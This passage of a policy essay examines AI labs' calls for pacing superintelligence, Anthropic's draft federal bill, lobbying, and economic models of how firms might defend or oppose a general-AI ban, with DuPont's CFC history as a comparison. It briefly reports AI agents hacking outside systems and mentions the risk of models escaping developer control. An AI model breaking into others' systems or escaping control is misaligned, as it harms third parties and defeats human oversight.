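The other essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a system with good values if they could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way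 that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

OpenAI seems to have come as close as any lab to endorsing a ban. Its position resembles the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition, but it would rely on standards agreed between the labs instead of the consent of scientists and the public. OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Diario TI points out that the essay does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

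OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as picking from ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A lab might therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more capable. Unless the other evaluations OpenAI proposes detected this, companies could still sell general agents under its limits.

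### Chip, cloud and software companies

The companies that supply or compete with the labs have asked for less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, so it belongs with testing measures. It is voluntary and would not require any company to slow down or buy fewer chips.

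Chip makers can also pressure a lab that supports limits they dislike. Amodei says Anthropic's support for controls on chip exports to China has caused problems with industry partners on whom it is "very dependent". He did not name them, but Nvidia has publicly opposed such controls.

Microsoft's position is more qualified. In May 2023 it backed licences for highly capable models. In its September 2026 draft policy on human control, it makes a promise about its own conduct but does not call for a ban or a slowdown.

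The large software companies that might gain most from a ban do not appear to have asked for one. Olson would say that each prefers to let the others pay for the campaign. They also have a simpler reason to keep quiet, which is that publicly asking for a ban on general agents would mean telling shareholders that agents threaten their business. Salesforce and ServiceNow have been telling shareholders the opposite. The companies' silence is therefore poor evidence about whether a ban would make them richer.

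### Why a call for limits proves so little

A lab leader can be both sincere and self-interested, though critics of the labs often treat these as alternatives. Ojha thinks Amodei is earnest, and also that large established companies often ask for regulation because it suits them. In the race model, a lab that fears a catastrophe and a lab that wants to stop wasting money would both ask for a joint slowdown.

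Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. He concludes that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This seems right, because the case for outside regulation does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

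A lab leader's statements can be weak evidence of his motives. Suppose you think he is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial, and that 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of commercial ones would call for a joint slowdown. Hearing him call for one raises the chance that he is sincere only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose he instead delays a valuable model while his rivals carry on. If 40% of sincere leaders and 10% of commercial ones would do that, the chance rises from 50% to 80%.

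The most useful evidence is conduct that would be a mistake for a company that cared only about profit. A lab might accept a burden that its rivals avoid, keep asking for strict rules after it falls behind, or ask for the same rules in private as in public. But some apparent sacrifices have commercial explanations. A company may delay a model because it is unreliable or because releasing it could lead to lawsuits.

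### What the labs gave up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought contradicted its warnings. They included about $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team to design its own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude had hacked outsiders because of a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted it.

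Amodei answered by listing choices that he said had hurt Anthropic. The company had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay probably sacrificed a significant part of a several-month lead. The company also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors use this to win customers. He also mentioned Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, at a time when regulation was unpopular.

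Amodei described the chips, the computing deals and the research spending as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including the letter. His main defence was the "race to the top", his term for the idea that a successful lab with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, which leads other labs to copy those practices. He said this works best if Anthropic is at the frontier, so he considered much of what Calvin criticised part of the plan.

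The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but he thinks other considerations compelled it in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Mowshowitz (2026) also responds to the race-to-the-top argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that others will copy its safety practices, they will copy the racing too. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. Amodei himself concedes that a lab in second place can still influence the others, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying in front.

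The Mythos delay is probably the best evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because the company had a finished product it could have sold more widely. But Anthropic was short of computing power and gave a limited group of partners access in the meantime, so it did not lose all the revenue a general release would have earned.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to value. It moved the start of training for the company's next model from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up about half its lead. At its third-quarter rate, the company sells about $7.8 billion of services in six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 20% (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late would lose Anthropic about $1.6 billion in sales.

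But Anthropic could recover some of the money by using the idle chips to serve customers while it waited. It also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, some of which could have been expensive.

Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models may be more costly, since a finished model could be earning money now. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google DeepMind's leader had supported pacing in September, so either he did not think it required Google to hold back these models, or he was waiting for the other labs to hold back theirs too.

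NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and described this as a "real competitive cost". But a purely commercial company might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems that year, so another incident could have brought lawsuits or a government order to stop.

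All these sacrifices are small compared with the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. A company that expected or wanted a lasting ban on general agents would hardly have signed those contracts. Anthropic's warnings could still be sincere, since a lab could believe that it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. It would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the government could stop a dangerous model:

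- The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
- An evaluator who found such a danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt its development, release or internal use.

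These conditions would be hard to meet. A model that seemed likely to kill 40 people and cause $900 million of damage would fall short of both thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that none of the incidents the leading labs have disclosed came close to either. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that the government could not act against other harms, such as fraud committed with AI.

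The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This looks like a change of position. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts the draft with Anthropic's June 2026 statement that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

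Critics dispute whether the draft was a strong federal law. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer. Anthropic's version overrode more state law and gave the government weaker enforcement powers. He concludes that Anthropic feared the government using its powers against Anthropic more than it feared the government lacking the powers to restrain every lab.

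Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was milder, calling the draft a "pretty reasonable" safety bill and more than other frontier labs had offered. He preferred some of its rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on writing new regulations and on emergency shutdowns. He suggested there might be a respectable reason for this, since a president who disliked a particular lab could easily abuse those powers.

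Anthropic had good reason to worry about that. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had lasted nearly three weeks. Under the draft, the government would probably have needed a judge's order for that suspension. Anthropic's experience could explain the draft's weak enforcement powers even if the company had no plan to avoid regulation, but a lab that wanted only to protect its sales would have asked for the same thing.

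Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as an attempt to turn the company's June proposals into legal language. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. Cimino also said any override of state law should be narrow, and promised to revise the wording. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

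Amodei's November essay is closer to the company's earlier position. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a lab from lawsuits. If Anthropic drafts a bill with these terms and the waiting period, its private requests will match its public ones much more closely.

The draft's limit on federal agencies matters most for a general-AI ban. An agency could not have stopped a model merely because it was autonomous and able to do most cognitive work. Congress could still have passed a ban later, but agencies could not have created one by regulation. Anthropic asked for this limit about a month after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, which suggests it wanted the power to slow AI to remain quite limited.

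### Lobbying and campaign money

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Over about a year, it also spent at least $90,000 in California promoting policies that favour building data centres. That lobbying serves its business more directly, since it expects to need much more computing power.

The companies have also taken opposite sides in elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who fifteen months later co-wrote OpenAI's essay on limiting superintelligence. Brockman gave his own money, but it funded opposition to some of the rules that might enforce such limits. Meta set up its own funds in 2025 to support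 state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation put Anthropic at odds with much of its own industry and with the White House, so it was riskier than publishing another essay. But the sum was small for the company, equal to less than three hours of sales at its third-quarter rate. These groups are mostly fighting over testing, transparency and whether states may write their own rules. None of them was set up to campaign for a ban on general AI.

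## How companies' interests could reverse once a ban exists

A lab that opposes a ban on general AI today might defend it ten years after it takes effect. Today the lab is weighing a ban against continuing a race it is already in. Ten years into a ban, that race would have ended. The lab would have customers, staff and computing power devoted to AI tools, and its knowledge of how to build general agents would be out of date. Repeal would also let in competitors that did not exist when the ban began. No AI company has been in this position, so the argument rests on economic theory and on what happened when governments restricted the gases that damage the ozone layer.

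### Why past investment makes a firm defend a policy

Coate and Morris argue in *Policy Persistence* (1995; journal version 1999) that policies last because firms spend money to take advantage of them and cannot get that money back. They call the common explanation, that firms organise to protect policies that benefit them, seriously incomplete. An industry strong enough to keep a subsidy was presumably strong enough to obtain one in the first place, so the subsidy would exist whatever had happened earlier.

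Their model has one firm, two periods and two sectors, A and B. A policy favours sector B, and moving between the sectors costs the firm s each time. In the second period, the most the firm would pay for the policy depends on where it already is:

if the firm is in A: profit in B with the policy − profit in A − s

if the firm is in B: profit in B with the policy − profit in A + s

A firm in A must spend s to move to B before it can benefit from the policy. A firm already in B has spent that money and would have to spend s again to return to A if the policy ended, so it would pay 2s more for the policy than a firm in A would. The politician also asks for a smaller contribution to keep the policy, because he cares somewhat about the country's total wealth and ending the policy would waste money on another move. Under some conditions, the policy exists in the second period only if it existed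 in the first. If moving is free, whether the policy existed before makes no difference.

The firm in this model gains from the policy wherever it starts, but it may not gain enough to cover the cost of lobbying. A general-AI ban could have a stronger effect, because it would close sector A. Suppose a lab would earn 100 from general agents or 90 from AI tools under a ban, and switching between the two businesses costs 20 (invented figures). Before the ban, the lab expects to earn 70 under it after paying to switch, instead of 100, so it would pay up to 30 to stop the ban. Once it has switched, it earns 90 under the ban and would earn 80 after repeal if it paid to switch back, so it would pay up to 10 to keep the ban.

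Coate and Morris say their result depends critically on ordinary citizens being too scattered to lobby against the firm. That assumption fits AI poorly, since chip makers would probably lobby for repeal and safety campaigners would probably lobby to keep the ban. Coate and Morris also find that the policy may lapse when several firms benefit, because, as Olson argued, each can leave the lobbying to the others. Their theory therefore fits a few large labs better than hundreds of narrow-tool firms.

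### Owners who paid for the ban's benefits

A ban could also win defenders who never made any extra money from it. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argued that the gains went to whoever was in the industry when the programme began, and that the price of entry then rose to include the benefit.

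Suppose a firm that sells tax software earns $1 billion a year, and a ban raises this to $1.5 billion. If investors want a 10% annual return, the firm's value rises from $10 billion to $15 billion, and its owners at the time gain $5 billion. A buyer who then pays $15 billion earns 10% a year, which is no more than it could earn elsewhere. But if repeal cuts the profit back to $1 billion, the buyer loses a third of its money, so it has as much reason to fight repeal as the first owners had.

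*The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) puts "beneficiaries" in quotation marks for this reason. The owners of AI tool companies could therefore still care about the ban even if their companies earned ordinary profits.

A lab could end up in the same position by buying narrow-tool firms with the money it no longer spent on the race. The prices would already include the ban's benefits, and repeal would reduce the firms' value.

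### The race example some years into a ban

In the earlier example of labs racing to build general agents, a lab with a 40% chance of winning expected $1,100 billion from the race and $600 billion from AI tools under a ban, so it opposed the ban.

Suppose the ban passes anyway. Some years later, the lab's tools earn 900, because it has better products and more customers. Restarting the race would cost 700 instead of 500, because the lab would have to rehire researchers and rebuild its training systems. Its chance of winning has fallen to 25%. If the winner would still gain 4,000, racing is now worth

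25% × 4,000 − 700 = 300

The lab would lose 600 if the ban were repealed, so it defends the ban. Its incentive to keep the ban is stronger than its original incentive to oppose it, because it stood to lose only 500 from the ban's passage.

The next table shows how much each change contributes.

| What has changed since the ban began | Value of racing | Value of the ban | The lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|
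| Nothing | 1,100 | 600 | Opposes the ban |
| Tool profits rise to 900 | 1,100 | 900 | Opposes it |
| The cost of racing rises to 700 | 900 | 600 | Opposes it |
| The chance of winning falls to 25% | 500 | 600 | Defends it, narrowly |
| Tool profits and the cost of racing both rise | 900 | 900 | Indifferent |
| All three | 300 | 900 | Defends it |

The lost lead is the only change that would reverse the lab's position by itself. But even a lab that kept its 40% chance would be indifferent once its tools earned 900 and restarting cost 700.

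If four equally strong companies entered the race, each would have a 25% chance of winning. Two labs that dominated before a ban could easily face two new rivals after it, because any company that had spent the ban selling the most capable AI tools the law allowed would have the engineers, customers and computing power to compete.

Better chips might make restarting cheaper, but with a 25% chance of winning, the cost would have to fall from 700 to 100 before the lab became indifferent. A larger prize could also make the lab favor restarting, but it would have to exceed 6,400.

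The result is much less robust if general agents would leave the market for tools intact. If a lab that loses the race can still earn 900 from tools, racing is worth 975, and the lab slightly prefers repeal. Former leaders would therefore defend a ban mainly if they expected a rival's general agents to destroy the business they had built under the ban.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont resisted limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for about a decade, then supported the limits and eventually urged the US government to tighten them. CFCs are gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. At the time, DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's.

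DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them.

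By then the United States had banned most CFC aerosols, while most European governments had not. Maxwell and Briscoe say American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with too many factories, so they could not raise their prices faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had been looking for substitutes, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. Smith (1998) reports that DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year developing substitutes in the 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s.

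British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be prudent to limit CFC emissions worldwide and supported an international agreement to do so. It thought companies could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years, but only if the market or the law gave them a reason to.

DuPont supported a limit but did not yet want a ban. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations quoted in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), says that DuPont and other American producers had endorsed something like a freeze but "screamed bloody murder" at the idea of halving production. Governments agreed to that cut in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont ultimately backed the protocol because it feared stricter American rules and because US officials could assure it that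 European producers would gain no advantage. The labs similarly insisted in 2026 that their rivals should accept the same limits.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, DuPont called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. An international panel of scientists had just found that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected.

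DuPont's later behaviour fits Coate and Morris's theory fairly well. Smith finds that its research spending on substitutes reached the company's normal level only in 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. But in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995.

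Scientists had also found more evidence of ozone loss by 1991, so DuPont's investments may not be the main reason for this change. But the company had more to gain from an early deadline once it had substitutes to sell, because the substitutes could not compete with CFCs on price.

### The dispute over substitutes

Historians and economists disagree about whether DuPont changed its position because it already had substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest was central. CFCs had become barely profitable, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors, because they were harder to make. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

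Parson says there was no major breakthrough before the March 1988 decision. He says the crucial advances came later, and that companies made them because they expected restrictions. He traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, its British rival. Maxwell probably co-wrote that article, since Maxwell and Briscoe cite one of his on the British response from the same journal and year.

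To test whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough, Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. If they had, they should have rushed to patent it as soon as governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Instead, the number of patents was flat until that year and then rose gradually. Patents on CFC substitutes increased by about 400% relative to patents on similar industrial chemicals, or by about 135% using another method.

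Another explanation, the expiry of the patents on CFCs, may help to explain why CFCs earned so little by 1986, but it cannot explain why DuPont changed its position that year, because Smith dates the expiry to the 1940s. The explanation appears in *Du Pont*, a paper hostile to the company, which quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry supported the protocol because it could replace unpatented CFCs with more profitable compounds.

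These accounts can be reconciled, because Maxwell and Briscoe also describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited. The company knew which chemicals might work and expected to develop them better than most rivals could, but it did not have finished products for the main uses. A company may therefore support limits on what it sells before it has a replacement, if it is confident it can develop one.

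### Where the comparison with DuPont fails

AI labs may have no equivalent substitute to sell. A refrigerator that uses a different gas still keeps food cold, and the gas is such a small part of the cost that its price can rise severalfold without making the refrigerator much more expensive. But a customer who wants an agent to run a project without supervision couldn't get that by paying more for an AI tool, because the ban would prohibit such agents. The nearest substitute would be an agent that a person checks only occasionally, if the law allowed it.

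DuPont was also giving up much less than a leading AI lab would. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales, and the business was old and had low profit margins. A leading lab would be giving up the product that its investors expect to provide much of its growth. DuPont's substitutes also required difficult chemistry and expensive factories, which kept small producers out of the market, whereas labs selling AI tools would have to compete with cheap open-weight models.

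So DuPont's example is weak evidence that the labs would welcome a ban, but better evidence that a company will want to keep a banned product off the market once it has invested in a legal substitute.

Some of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though much less. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont objected that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway in 1990. A lab that sold supervised general models might similarly defend a ban on agents while fighting a rule allowing only narrow AI.

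DuPont also gained less than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to manufacturing that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for its substitute. Similarly, a lab could invest in AI tools, help keep a ban in force, and then find that its customers preferred ordinary software or a cheaper model.

### Companies that could turn against a ban

A firm that sells narrow tools might support a ban at first and later want it repealed. Suppose an accounting software firm adds purchasing, payroll and contracts, then builds an agent that handles all of them with little supervision. Regulators might classify that agent as general AI. If the ban protects the firm from $300 million of losses a year but blocks a product that would earn $500 million a year (both figures are invented), repeal would be worth $200 million a year to the firm.

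The firm would do even better if regulators raised the limit just enough to permit its product, because it could then earn the $500 million and still avoid the $300 million loss. Successful narrow-tool firms might therefore ask for exemptions before asking for repeal. Salesforce and ServiceNow could do so sooner than most because they already sell agents.

Hyperscalers that supported a ban could come to favour repeal because of computing power they have already paid for. A company might welcome a ban because it no longer has to build more data centres, but then find that customers don't need all of those it has. Suppose a data centre could earn $4 billion a year at full use, and customers use 60% of it. If repeal raised this to 90%, the company would earn another $1.2 billion a year without building anything. This reason for repeal would be strongest early in a ban, because a company that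 didn't replace its idle chips as they wore out would eventually have little spare capacity.

Some labs that prepare for a ban's repeal might never support the ban. In the race example, suppose a lab spends 200 to keep its best researchers together, working on safety and AI tools. This cuts the cost of restarting from 700 to 300 and gives the lab a 50% chance of winning. Racing would then be worth 1,700, compared with 900 from tools, so the lab would want repeal.

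If the ban is repealed, racing would be worth 300 without the team and 1,400 more with it. Keeping the team costs 200, so it is worthwhile if the chance of repeal is above 200 ÷ 1,400, or about 14%.

Labs' expectations could therefore affect whether a ban survives. A lab that expects the ban to last lets its research team go and later has reason to defend the ban, while one that expects repeal keeps its team and has reason to lobby for repeal. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would make it harder to keep such a team up to date.

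### How an end date would change investment

If a ban had an announced end date, companies would plan around it. Suppose a lab could spend 400 on new AI tools that would earn it an extra 100 a year for as long as the ban lasted, and nothing afterwards. Ignoring interest, the investment would pay off only if the ban lasted more than four years.

| Length of the ban | Gain or loss from investing in tools | What the lab probably does | What it wants as the end date approaches |
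|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −100 | Keeps its research team and prepares to restart | For the ban to end on time |
| 10 years | +600 | Invests in tools and lets the team shrink | An extension |

A short ban would therefore be more likely to end on schedule, while a long one might create companies that ask for it to be extended. Similarly, in Coate and Morris's model, a firm that expects a policy to last only one period moves to the favoured sector only if it can earn more than 2s extra there, which is the cost of moving there and back.

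Companies also have to believe that the ban will end on its stated date. Coate and Morris show that politicians may reject a temporary policy that would benefit everyone because they correctly expect their successors to keep it after it becomes harmful. Similarly, a member of Congress who would accept a three-year pause on AI might vote against it for fear that it would become permanent. A believable end date could make a ban easier to pass and give companies less reason to defend it later.

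An end date would also lower what investors pay for the firms that a ban protects. *Transitional Gains Transfers*, an article in the Cato Journal, describes how people considering a move to Alaska for the state's cash payments give those payments less weight if they doubt they will last. Similarly, if a ban added $500 million to the tax-software firm's annual profit, buyers would pay about $5 billion extra for the firm if the ban were permanent, but only about $1.9 billion extra if it lasted five years.

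Buyers who paid the lower price would not lose money when the ban expired on schedule, because they had allowed for it. But on the ban's last day, a permanent extension would still be worth $5 billion to them, so they would have as much reason to lobby as the owners of a similar firm facing repeal. Their task would be harder, because they would need legislators to pass a new law, while the owners facing repeal would only need to stop one from passing.

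If a ban instead ended once certain conditions were met, companies could lobby over those conditions. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, the pause could not end until the new federal department was fully staffed. A lab that had kept its research team would therefore want Congress to fund the department quickly. A firm profiting from the pause could prolong it by arguing for a smaller budget, without having to say that it supported a ban.
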